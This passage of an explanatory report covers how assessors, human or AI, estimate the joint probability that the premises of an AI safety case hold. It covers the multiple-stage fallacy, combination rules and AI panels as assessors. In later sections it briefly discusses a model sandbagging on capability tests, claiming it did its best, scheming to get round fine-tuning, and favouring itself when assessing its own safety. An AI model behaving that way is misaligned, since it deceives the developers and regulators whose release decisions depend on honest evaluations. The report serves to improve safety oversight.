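| A model that fails the tasks would fail at real attacks | Attackers have weeks, but the tests took hours | 92% | 86% | 8% |
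| The testers brought out the model's full ability | They tried only one kind of scaffolding | 93% | 80% | 6% |
| New tools will not add the missing skill before the next review | Prompting methods are improving quickly | 90% | 72% | 8% |

The assessor fills in the reasons and the conditional probabilities, and a computer works out the last two columns. The chance that all four premises hold is 72%, so the chance that at least one fails is 28%. The last column divides this 28% among the premises according to which one fails first. For example, the second premise's share is 94% × 8%, the chance that the first premise holds and the second doesn't. Only one premise can be the first to fail, so the shares add up to 28%. The sheet should show this total prominently, because 6% and 8% look harmless on their own.

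The direct estimate of 88% was 16 percentage points higher than the computed one, and the assessor has to explain the difference. For a joint probability of 88%, each of the four conditional probabilities would have to be about 97%. An assessor who still believes the 88% estimate should say which doubts were exaggerated. The original answers stay on the sheet so that nobody can quietly raise them until the result is high enough for a release.

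The last question on the sheet is what else would have to be true for the argument to work. The assessor might answer that the model must not have sandbagged, which would add a fifth row and lower the result further. A second reviewer, whose task is to show that the argument is insufficient, fills in a separate copy without seeing the first.

The developer can also check whether an assessor has understood the conditional questions by asking about two premises in the opposite order. The sheet gives 94% × 92%, or 86%, for the first two premises together. If the assessor later gives 90% for the second premise alone and 90% for the first given the second, the product is 81%. The product should be the same in either order, so at least one of these answers needs more thought.

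Each assessor gives ten answers for an argument with four premises, not counting this check, but would have to give 56 for one with 27 premises, which few reviewers would complete carefully. A developer with a long argument could use a separate sheet for each part and then combine the results, again using conditional probabilities. The sheet can't correct individual estimates if they are all too high.

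### How well the evidence supports each format

The formats below are in order of how strongly the evidence suggests that they would reduce the overestimation of joint probabilities.

| Format | Main evidence | Tried on safety arguments? |
|---|---|---|
| Single estimates in view | Joint estimates for marbles were 0.08 too high instead of 0.20 | By Cyra and Górski with six students, but the direction of their errors is unknown |
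| Conditional estimates and a computed product | Always consistent, and multiplying the marble students' average estimates would have removed most of their error | Barrett and colleagues multiplied illustrative figures for part of an AI safety case |
| A practice sum or pie chart | Both reduced the unlikelihood effect, but the tests involved adding, not multiplying | Apparently not |
| Discussion and payment for accuracy | Fewer conjunction errors about Linda, but nobody measured joint estimates | Review by colleagues is routine, but its effect on joint estimates is unknown |
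| Asking first how convincing the argument is | Asking about typicality first reduced conjunction errors about Linda | Apparently not |
| Counts | Fewer conjunction errors when people see all the questions together, with mixed results otherwise | Apparently not |
| Coherence correction | Removes contradictions, but can keep much of the bias | Apparently not |
| Reviewing to refute | Practitioners report finding faults, which is a different problem from combining premises badly | Yes, but its effect on joint estimates is unknown |
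| Asking for the chance that at least one premise fails | People underestimate such chances, so this format could keep the bias | Apparently not |

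## Errors in the opposite direction

Multiplying the premises' probabilities can also give a figure that is too low. An assessor who cautiously rates seven independent premises at 0.90 each, when the true probability of each is 0.95, gets 0.48 instead of 0.70.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, which is listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying these to get a tiny result. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive, including one when voters start to look hard at the candidates and an endgame in which party leaders might try to stop him. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each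 stage, and 0.5^6 is about 1.6%.

By March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky's main criticism is that each probability should have been conditional on Trump having passed the earlier stages, since a candidate who has already survived four is probably stronger than he looked at the start. According to the wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver's low overall figure might have been reasonable in advance, and his mistake was more likely to give each of the last two stages only 50%.

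Yudkowsky adds that people often overlook other routes to the same outcome, so some of the listed stages may not be necessary. People also prefer to assign probabilities near the middle of the scale, so a long enough list of stages can make any outcome look unlikely. Someone who wants a low estimate therefore has a reason to keep adding stages.

Moderate errors at each stage can badly distort the result. In a review of his mistake, quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver wrote that a figure such as 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. Raising the probability of each of six stages from 50% to 70% increases the result more than sevenfold, from about 1.6% to 12%.

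Most published comments on the forecast blame the probabilities Silver multiplied rather than the method of multiplying them. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* attributes the error to ignoring dependence between the stages. NECSI, a complex-systems institute, objects in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking Nate Silver on Trump* that treating the stages as independent leads to mathematical inconsistencies, since other candidates face difficulties too. If each of twelve candidates had to win six coin tosses, their chances would add up to only 19%, although one of them would almost certainly be nominated. The election forecaster Sam Wang wrote in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016) that the data had pointed to Trump for a long time and that Silver had gone beyond them. Silver called his early figures "subjective odds", according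 to Grindley in *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*.

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman multiplied the chances of many steps going right and got a low figure. He replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that all his estimates were already conditional and that he knew of no other plausible route to revival. He also denied wanting a low answer, saying he had set a threshold beforehand and would have signed up for cryonics if his estimate had passed it. But he accepted that it is very hard to imagine several surprising steps having succeeded and then judge the next one properly. He admitted that his first version had so many "other" categories that they alone implied a 75% chance of failure.

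Kaufman thinks estimating in stages is usually a good method, partly because it counteracts the planning fallacy. Businesses use it to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can measure the rate at each step among people who reached it, so its figures are conditional without anyone having to imagine that the earlier steps were completed. An assessor of a safety argument has no such data. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who said that its top forecasters used staged estimates all the time.

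None of this establishes how often the method fails. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky picked Silver's forecast after it had started to go wrong.

### Supposing is weaker than learning

Experiments support Yudkowsky's claim that people adjust too little when they only imagine that earlier stages succeeded. In *Updating* (2012), Zhao, Crupi and colleagues asked 60 Princeton students how likely it was that Bill Clinton had won, or lost, particular states in the 1992 presidential election. A third of them first saw the actual result for another state on a website. Another third only supposed that result, and the rest heard nothing about another state.

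The students who heard nothing gave an average probability of 0.51. Those who supposed that Clinton had got the same result elsewhere gave 0.53, and those who learned it gave 0.64. The students who learned a result were also more accurate. They scored 0.18 on a scale where lower is better and answering 50% every time scores 0.25, while those who supposed it scored almost exactly 0.25.

In two further experiments with cards, students who supposed a fact were again less accurate than those who learned it, but their estimates were no lower on average. So supposing a fact doesn't always lower estimates, but it does when the fact ought to raise them, as it would if the premises of a safety argument tend to be true together.

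In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) found much the same with two bags of blue and orange balls. A computer secretly chose a bag and drew a ball, and people estimated how likely it was to have come from each bag. When they had to imagine the ball's colour instead of seeing it, their errors were more than 50% larger, and they changed their estimates too little. Imagining both colours side by side removed the extra error, but only if the two colours were equally informative.

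An assessor could try something similar by rating a premise twice, once assuming the earlier premise is true and once assuming it is false. If the two ratings are the same, the assessor either thinks the premises are unrelated or has ignored the assumption. This may or may not make the estimates more accurate, because learning that a premise is true is rarely exactly as informative as learning that it is false.

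These results are a problem for the format in which a computer multiplies an assessor's conditional estimates. If the assessor barely adjusts the estimates when asked to suppose that other premises hold, the computed probability will be close to the product of the unconditional estimates.

### Premises that tend to be true together

An inability argument might have two premises: the tasks predict real hacking ability, and the testers brought out the model's full ability. Suppose there's an 80% chance that the team had enough time, in which case both premises are true. If it didn't, each premise has a 50% chance of being true, independently of the other.

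Each premise then has a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, and multiplying the two gives 0.81. But the probability that both are true is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.85. Given that the first premise is true, the second has a probability of 0.85 / 0.90, or about 0.94, because the first being true makes it more likely that the team had time. An assessor who raises the second premise only from 0.90 to 0.91 will get 0.82 and miss most of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85.

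The gap grows with the number of premises. If seven premises all depended on the team's time in this way, their joint probability would be 0.80, while the plain product would be 0.48. That underestimate of 0.32 is larger than the Basel students' average overestimate for pairs of marbles. But this case is extreme, because whether new tools will add a missing skill next year, for instance, has little to do with how much time the testers had.

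Dependence might explain why people give high joint estimates. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, discusses a burglar who has a 90% chance of picking each of a safe's ten locks. The textbook probability of opening all ten is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and people supposedly guess much higher. But anyone who watched a burglar open nine locks would conclude that the burglar is very good and will almost certainly open the tenth. Van Gelder suggests that people imagine the locks opening one by one and raise their estimates with each one.

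A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose an observer judges the burglar as if they had seen nine successes and one failure, and counts each opened lock as one more success. The chances are then 9/10 for the first lock, 10/11 for the second, and so on up to 18/19 for the tenth. Their product is 9/19, or about 0.47, well above 0.35.

Van Gelder presents his idea as a conjecture. It can't justify the errors with marbles and spinners, because people already knew the chances and could learn nothing from one draw about the next. No kind of dependence can justify a conjunction error. And if supposing a success barely changes people's estimates, as it did for Zhao's students, careful conditioning seems unlikely to explain most high joint estimates. Still, the premises of a safety argument are more like the burglar's locks than like marbles, so a reviewer whose joint estimate is above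 the plain product may have a good reason.

### Claims that support a conclusion in different ways

By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby had stopped recommending the plain product and the sum of doubts for general use, because both reduce confidence at each level of an argument. Confidence in the top claim therefore always ends up very low and depends little on the argument's structure. In their view, an argument's logic requires every claim to be true, but claims can support the conclusion in different ways, and the calculation should reflect how they do so.

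Some claims cover different parts of the conclusion. A developer might make one claim for each hazard, for example. Bloomfield and Rushby then take a weighted average, where each weight w is that part's share of the total risk and c is the confidence in the claim about it:

confidence in the conclusion = w₁ × c₁ + w₂ × c₂ + …

In their example, one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, another for 30%, and everything else for 10%. If confidence in the three claims is 90%, 95% and 80%, confidence in the conclusion is 90.5%.

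Other claims are *diverse*, which means that they support the same conclusion on different grounds. For these, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts:

doubt about the conclusion = doubt about claim 1 × doubt about claim 2 × …

Suppose engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code. Tests leave them with 5% doubt, and an automatic analysis of the code leaves them with 10%. If the two methods fail independently, only 0.5% doubt remains. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the resulting 99.5% by their confidence that the methods are diverse and independent. If that confidence is only 90%, the final figure is about 90%, which is lower than the 95% from tests alone.

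They keep the product rule for claims that build on one another, with each probability conditional on the earlier claims. The rule therefore applies to the fragment about detecting a new kind of attack and shutting the model down, where each stage depends on the one before. They still suggest the plain product and the sum of doubts as extra checks, because both are sensitive to weak claims.

The choice of rule can matter more than the estimates. Bloomfield and Rushby apply several rules to three claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

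| How the claims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All necessary and independent | Plain product | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the earlier ones | Product of conditional probabilities | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal part of the risk | Average | 0.85 |
| Each supports the same conclusion independently | Product of doubts | 0.997 |

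Many people mistakenly average the parts' probabilities when they estimate a joint probability. The average is too high if the conclusion needs every part to hold. A weighted average is correct if only one part will turn out to matter and each part's weight is the chance that it will be the one. For example, a vehicle's chance of driving safely on a given day is the average of its chances in rain, snow and sunshine, weighted by how likely each is that day.

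An attacker can choose whichever type of cyberattack the model is best at, so claims about different types don't cover separate parts of the risk, even though they appear to. Suppose a developer is 90% confident, for each of three types, that the model can't help. If the three claims are independent, the chance that the model can't help with any of them is 73%, lower than the 90% average.

Bloomfield and Rushby would answer that they calculate confidence only after a logical review has found every claim to be true. Such a review should catch a claim with almost no support, but it doesn't deal with the small doubts that remain about each accepted claim, which add up in a long argument.

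An inability argument can use diverse support, usually for a single premise. For example, a developer might use fine-tuning and trends across similar models to support the premise that the model did not sandbag. If these leave 10% and 20% doubt on their own and are independent, together they leave 2%, so the premise deserves a probability of 98%. The argument still needs all its other premises to hold. Both kinds of evidence could also fail for the same reason, such as the model hiding its ability from the start and resisting the fine-tuning.

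### Thorough arguments with low scores

People often complain that multiplying the premises' probabilities penalizes thoroughness. Suppose one developer lists four independent premises at 0.95 each and gets 0.81. A more careful developer makes the same argument, notices that it depends on three more premises, also at 0.95, and gets a lower score of 0.70.

The complaint is a fair criticism of comparing the two scores, but 0.70 is the better estimate. The first developer got 0.81 by leaving out three premises that its argument also needs, which amounts to treating them as certain. A regulator could avoid rewarding the omission by giving both developers the same list of premises to rate.

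Splitting an existing premise is different, because it adds nothing to the argument. If a premise at 0.95 consists of two independent and equally likely claims, each claim should get about 0.975. An assessor who gives each of them 0.95 ends up with 0.90. Either the assessor has discovered doubts that the original figure didn't reflect, or the new figures are too low because people are reluctant to go near 100%. The error from this reluctance grows with the number of claims. Twenty independent claims at 0.99 have a joint probability of 0.82, but an assessor who gives each of them 0.95 gets 0.36.

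In the fictional dialogue *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a pessimist argues that if two dozen things change once people can no longer correct an AI, people's solutions won't all work on the first critical try. An optimist asks whether this is the multiple stage fallacy, which the pessimist usually mocks. The answer depends on whether all the solutions have to work and how strongly their successes are linked, and counting the changes can't settle either question.

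Averaging has the opposite fault, because a developer can raise the average by splitting a strong claim into smaller ones. In an example that Bloomfield and Rushby take from Graydon and Holloway, two claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If the developer replaces the strong claim with ten smaller ones at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived. They argue that a tenth of a test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole campaign, so the smaller claims would get lower figures.

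Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, label each claim true, false or uncertain instead of giving it a number. A claim counts as true only if strong knowledge supports it or someone can reliably control it, and any uncertain claim in their method makes the top claim uncertain too. In their example, software looks for cracks in photographs of a structure, and the top claim stays uncertain because human experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person than by looking at the photographs.

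This method avoids a false impression of precision, but it can overstate or understate doubt. A single unresolved doubt has the same effect whether it is large or small. But if seven premises each have a 5% chance of being false and all count as true, the top claim also counts as true, and the combined doubt is ignored. Hafver and colleagues see the first effect as useful because it prompts assessors to keep working on the argument. They have not yet tested the method on real cases.

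### Which error is likelier for an inability argument

Whether an assessor is more likely to overestimate or underestimate depends on how they arrive at the figure. A direct estimate of the chance that all the premises hold will probably be too high, since most experiments have found overestimates. A product of separate estimates could be too low, especially if there are many premises and the assessor ignored links between them.

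Two of Yudkowsky's objections have little force here. An inability argument needs most of its premises, so there are few alternative routes to its conclusion. The person who lists the premises also usually wants a high probability. A sceptic has a reason to add stages, but a developer who wants to release a model has a reason to list few premises and rate each one generously. The risk of underestimating the probability is greater when a critic of the company draws up the list.

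Dependence between premises and the preference for middling figures remain serious objections, although a developer's wish to release may counteract the second. On balance, a developer's own figure for an inability argument is more likely to be too high than too low. This judgment is based on incentives and on experiments with other tasks, because nobody has measured either error in real safety cases.

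### The costs of each error

A low joint probability doesn't mean that the model is probably dangerous, because a model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety fails. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that takes this into account:

R = P × R(argument correct) + (1 − P) × R(argument not correct)

Suppose the chance of serious harm is 0.1% if the argument is correct and 5% if it isn't. If the argument has a 70% chance of being correct, the overall risk is about 1.6%. An assessor who puts that chance at 85% will calculate a risk of about 0.8%, and one who puts it at 55% will calculate about 2.3%. The two errors change the calculated risk by the same amount, but they can lead to decisions with very different consequences.

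Suppose that approving an unsafe model does 99 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. Then a developer should approve a model only if it is more than 99% likely to be safe. If overconfidence leads the developer to approve a model that is 90% likely to be safe, the expected loss compared with holding it back is 0.10 × 99 − 0.90 × 1 = 9 units, where one unit is the harm from holding back a safe model. If excessive caution leads the developer to hold back a model that is 99.9% likely to be safe, the expected loss compared with approving it is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 99 = 0.9 units, and no amount of caution can raise that loss above one unit.

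The ratio of 99 is an illustration. If the two errors were equally bad, the developer should approve any model that was more likely safe than not. For severe harms, there are good reasons to think that approving an unsafe model is much worse than holding back a safe one. A developer that holds back a safe model can gather more evidence and release the model later, but a developer can't undo a successful attack on a power grid or recall a model that people have already downloaded.

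Holding back a safe model still does harm. People go without its benefits, which might include finding security flaws before attackers do, and a less careful company may release a similar model first. Estimates that are always too low also stop being useful as warnings. If every safety case scores 20%, executives will learn to ignore the score, even when it is accurate.

### Simple checks

A reviewer can look for both errors without knowing the true probability.

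| Question about the joint figure | What follows |
|---|---|
| Is it higher than the figure for the weakest premise? | If so, it is too high for those estimates, however the premises are linked |
| Is it lower than one minus the sum of the doubts? | If so, it is too low for those estimates |
| Did the assessor judge each later premise on the supposition that the earlier ones hold? | If not, and the premises tend to be true together, the product is too low |
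| Would the argument still work without one of the premises? | If so, multiplying by that premise's probability makes the figure too low |
| Does the argument need a premise that isn't on the list? | If so, the figure is probably too high |

Reviewers can also test whether an assessor took the suppositions seriously. For example, an assessor might give a 90% chance that the testers brought out the model's full ability, supposing that the tasks are realistic. If a later experiment confirms that the tasks are realistic and reveals nothing else relevant, the estimate should stay at 90%, because it already assumed realistic tasks. If the assessor raises it to 96%, the earlier figure was too low by the assessor's own standards, and the estimates for the remaining premises probably need the same correction.

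## AI models as assessors

Giving a probability to every premise of a long safety case takes a lot of expert time, and two experts may give very different figures. Barrett and colleagues therefore tried a panel of AI models instead. Developers who adopt such panels will need to know whether AI models also overestimate joint probabilities.

### A panel of fifty copies

The panel worked like a structured group of human experts, but all 50 members were copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers gave the copies 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or regulatory policy analyst. They also made the model's answers more random than usual so that the copies would disagree more.

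Each copy read about a possible event and estimated its probability. If the estimates had a standard deviation below 10 percentage points, the panel stopped. Otherwise, every copy received a summary of the round, including the individual answers, and estimated again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose estimates changed little between rounds. A copy that kept repeating a wrong figure would therefore count for more than one that revised its estimate for a good reason.

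The researchers first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened, even though the humans had newer information. But the panel also gave less extreme probabilities, and good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If 40 of the 100 events had happened, someone who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell a likely event from an unlikely one.

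The panel then judged eight doubts about the safety case for hacking. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being justified, including the concern that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. The eighth, that a model might scheme and get round fine-tuning, got only 19%. Across ten runs of the whole procedure, the results had standard deviations of 4 to 7 points, so the figures are reproducible, but they could still be wrong in the same way every time.

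The panel considers one doubt or premise at a time, so someone still needs a rule for combining its figures. The result depends heavily on whether the doubts are linked. If the eight doubts are independent, the chance that none is justified is about 0.03%, but if they are linked, it could be as high as 27%. Neither figure describes a real system, because Barrett and colleagues expect developers to resolve most of these doubts. A developer could instead ask the models for the joint probability directly, but that would work only if the models are good at estimating it.

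### Memorised problems and new ones

The Linda problem is famous, so an AI model has probably seen it and its answer during training. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence about how the model would judge a new argument.

The clearest example is Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that chooses between options and gives each a probability instead of writing text. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Jev answered the original conjunction problem correctly all 500 times. On an edited version about a different person, it was wrong all 500 times and gave the wrong option an average probability of about 97%.

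They then tested Jev on 30 more scenarios and found that it was wrong in 54% of 15,000 answers, which is no better than guessing between two options. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. On two others, switching the order of the options changed its answers from all wrong to all right. Imperatrice and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove Jev memorised the original, because the edited version may have been harder for some other reason.

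A developer can also check for memorised answers by changing a problem so that the familiar answer is wrong. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) contains a version of the Linda problem in which the description states that Linda is active in the feminist movement. The options are that she is a bank teller and that she is active in the feminist movement. The second option is certain to be true, but a model that repeats the textbook answer will choose "bank teller".

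General-purpose models have done better than Jev on less familiar material. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, March 2026) compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans who had estimated, before the 2020 presidential election, the chances that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win certain individual states and pairs of states. GPT-5 answered the same questions while playing each of the 553 people in turn, and could see only its seven most recent answers.

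GPT-5 made conjunction errors in 18.8% of its joint estimates, compared with 58.5% for the people. In 37% of the people's errors, the joint estimate was higher than both component estimates, but this almost never happened with GPT-5. Its errors mostly fell between the two components, as averaging them would produce, though it can't have averaged every time. The researchers had told GPT-5 to answer as if it didn't know the result. It rated Trump's chances in Georgia above Biden's, although Biden won the state, so it wasn't just recalling the winners.

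Error rates were lower still in *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, July 2026), which tested five models on 50 conjunction items in English. Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 made no conjunction errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 made them 5% of the time, and Mistral Large 10%. But when the evidence became stronger step by step, the same models' estimates moved in the wrong direction in 28% to 33% of comparisons. A safety assessor has to do both tasks, because evidence about a premise often arrives gradually.

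These tests count conjunction errors, so, as with people, they can't show how much a model overestimates.

### Joint estimates and a model's other answers

Asking for related estimates together seems to make models more consistent. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) wrote new problems modeled on the Linda problem. In one, models estimate the probability that Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Jhang sometimes asked for the joint and component probabilities in one conversation and sometimes asked for each in a separate conversation.

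Asking the questions in separate conversations raised the joint estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points relative to the less likely component. This doesn't mean that the models usually made conjunction errors. Even in separate conversations, Sonnet's average joint estimate was below its average for the less likely component. Jhang didn't compare the joint estimates with a correct figure, so the lower ones weren't necessarily more accurate.

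Jhang also asked models for five weighted estimates instead of one and averaged them, but found no confirmed improvement on the conjunction problems. Results on other tasks were mixed. In one test, four other models had to update a probability after new evidence. Their average error was 5.1 points when they gave one direct estimate, 10.5 when they gave five weighted estimates, and 0.8 when Jhang told them to work through the arithmetic. When a problem can be solved by calculation, asking a model to do the calculation is better than asking it for more estimates.

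The best evidence on whether models overestimate joint probabilities comes from *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), which tested seven frontier models in October. Some of its questions concern a claim that is true only if several smaller claims are all true. The model reads reports from sources of varying reliability. In separate conversations, it then estimates the probability of the whole claim, the probability of one part, and the probability of the whole claim if that part is true or false. By the *law of total probability*, these figures should satisfy:

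P(whole) = P(part true) × P(whole if part true) + P(part false) × P(whole if part false)

If one part is false, the whole claim is false, so the last term is zero and only the product rule remains. In one example, the correct probability is 0.487 for one part and 0.939 for the whole claim if that part is true, so the whole claim has a probability of about 0.46. If a model's own answers for these two probabilities multiply to 0.46 but it directly estimates 0.55 for the whole claim, its direct estimate is too high to be consistent with its other answers.

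By this test, direct estimates from Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to be too high, but those from Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to be too low, so models don't all share the human tendency to overestimate. Where these tendencies were clearest, estimates near 50% were off by about 5 percentage points for Haiku and DeepSeek and 8 for Gemini. These figures also include a second comparison, in which the model considered whether a source was reliable instead of whether part of the claim was true.

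The table's first column of results shows the average gap, in either direction, when the joint claims came with verbal descriptions such as "almost always correct" instead of numbers. The gaps are converted to percentage points as if the estimates were near 50%. The last column covers every type of problem Potash used for this test.

| Model | Gap between direct and calculated estimates | How often the calculated estimate was closer to the truth |
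|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 points | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 points | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8 points | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 9 points | 47% |
| GLM 5.3 | 11 points | 39% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16 points | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 20 points | 44% |

The last column shows that breaking a question into parts usually didn't make a model more accurate. For every model, the calculated estimate was closer to the truth less than half the time, because the estimates that went into it had their own errors. Opus's estimates were also more consistent than accurate, with an average error about three times as large as the average gap between its direct and calculated estimates. Some error was unavoidable, because the correct answers depended on exact numbers that the model received only as words.

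The gap is still a useful warning, because within each model, answers with a large gap had roughly two to five times the error of answers with a small one. A developer could therefore collect both estimates and investigate the premises where they differ most. Averaging the answers to several wordings of the question would remove some of the inconsistency, but in several models part of it remained under every wording Potash tried. Longer reasoning made no detectable difference.

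### Favouring the outcome in the question

Cho and Koshiyama's main test suggests one reason a model's component estimates might be too high. They gave 16 models 60 everyday scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked separately for the probabilities of success and failure. The two should add up to 100%. The average total was higher for 14 of the models, including GPT-5.4 (110%), and lower for Claude Opus 4.6 (95%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (92%).

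When a model's probabilities for success and failure add up to more than 100%, this shows that the model tends to give too much probability to whichever outcome the question mentions. Cho and Koshiyama call this optimism, but the total would be the same if the model swapped its two answers, so it can't show that the model favours good outcomes.

Jev has a similar tendency. In September 2026, Li, He and Li asked it separately whether each of three labels applied to a text, when exactly one had to apply (*Beyond Calibration*). Its three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, instead of 1. Other models can err in the opposite direction. When the researchers read Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities from the first word of its answer, it rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 cases.

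Developers usually word premises so that "yes" supports safety, as in "the testers brought out the model's full ability". This wording could lead a model to overestimate the probability of every premise, and therefore the product of those probabilities. Cho and Koshiyama chose scenarios with middling probabilities, so the effect may be smaller for very likely premises.

A developer can check for this bias by asking the model separately how likely each premise is to be true and how likely it is to be false. If the answers are 95% and 15%, at least one is too high. Warning the model about optimism may not be enough. When Cho and Koshiyama did so with GPT-5.4, its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which they count as only about a third of its bias.

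### Remedies that carry over from people

Code can multiply a model's conditional estimates as easily as a person's, though Potash's results show that this may not make the joint figure more accurate. A model can answer far more questions than a reviewer can, so long arguments are less of a problem. Potash's 1,590 questions to GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $4. Safety documents are much longer than his prompts, so they would cost more to process, but probably still far less than an expert's time.

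A developer can also ask an AI model each question in a new conversation, so that no estimate influences the next, whereas human reviewers can't forget an earlier joint estimate. Separate conversations would make it easy to run the missing experiment on AI models, using small programs with planted faults. None of the tests of joint estimates described here used a safety argument.

Conditional questions might also work better with AI models than with people, who adjust their estimates too little when they only suppose that an earlier premise is true. The developer could edit the documents to report the earlier premise as confirmed, then show them to a copy of the model that has never seen the originals. The copy might treat the premise as a fact it has learned, although nobody seems to have tested this on safety arguments.

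### Copies that share the same mistakes

Fifty copies of one model are likely to share many mistakes that fifty independent experts would not, because the copies learned from the same data. Suppose each copy's estimate has one error shared by all the copies and another that varies randomly between them, each typically 10 percentage points. A single copy will typically be off by about 14 points. Averaging 50 copies removes nearly all the random error but none of the shared error, so the average will still be off by about 10 points. The average of 50 assessors with equally large but unrelated errors would be off by only about 2.

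Given Jev's answers to the edited conjunction problem, a panel of 500 copies of Jev would have agreed on the wrong answer in the first round. Barrett and colleagues' rule ends the discussion once the panel agrees, so the discussion would have stopped there. In their forecasting test, the panel tended to disagree more on questions it got wrong, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Disagreement may therefore be a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

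Giving the copies different roles may not help much. When GPT-5 played people of different ages, genders and levels of education, these details had no clear effect on how often it made conjunction errors. Professional roles might matter more, but telling a model it is a power-grid engineer doesn't give it an engineer's knowledge.

A panel of models from different developers would probably favour the outcome in the question, as most of the models in *OptimismBench* did. Mixing developers might still improve the panel, because the models' errors in joint estimates would partly cancel out if some were too high and others too low, as in Potash's test.

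No published study seems to have measured how strongly the errors of such copies are correlated when they judge safety premises. A developer could measure this by giving a panel of 50 copies questions with known answers. If the panel's average answer is hardly more accurate than a single copy's, the copies share most of their error.

### A model that judges itself

The model that assesses a safety case may be the one the case is about, or a closely related model. Imperatrice and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark by Koo and colleagues that covers AI models' preference for their own outputs. This preference may or may not extend to claims about a model's safety, but there are other reasons for caution.

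One premise of an inability argument is that the model did not sandbag, or deliberately underperform. A model that hid its ability has a strong reason to claim that it did its best. If it is as likely to claim this as a model that did do its best, the answer is not evidence either way, and a developer who was 90% sure of the premise before asking should still be 90% sure afterwards.

A related model used as the assessor may have no reason to deceive anyone, but it could share the assessed model's blind spots. If neither model can identify a particular attack route, the assessor won't notice that the red team left it out. A human attacker might know that route and need the assessed model's help only with the other steps.

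Barrett and colleagues' panel gave its lowest figure, 19%, to the doubt that AI models might scheme. The estimate may be sensible, but every member of the panel was an AI model. Human experts or a model from another company could check such figures, although a developer may not want to show its confidential test results to a competitor's model.
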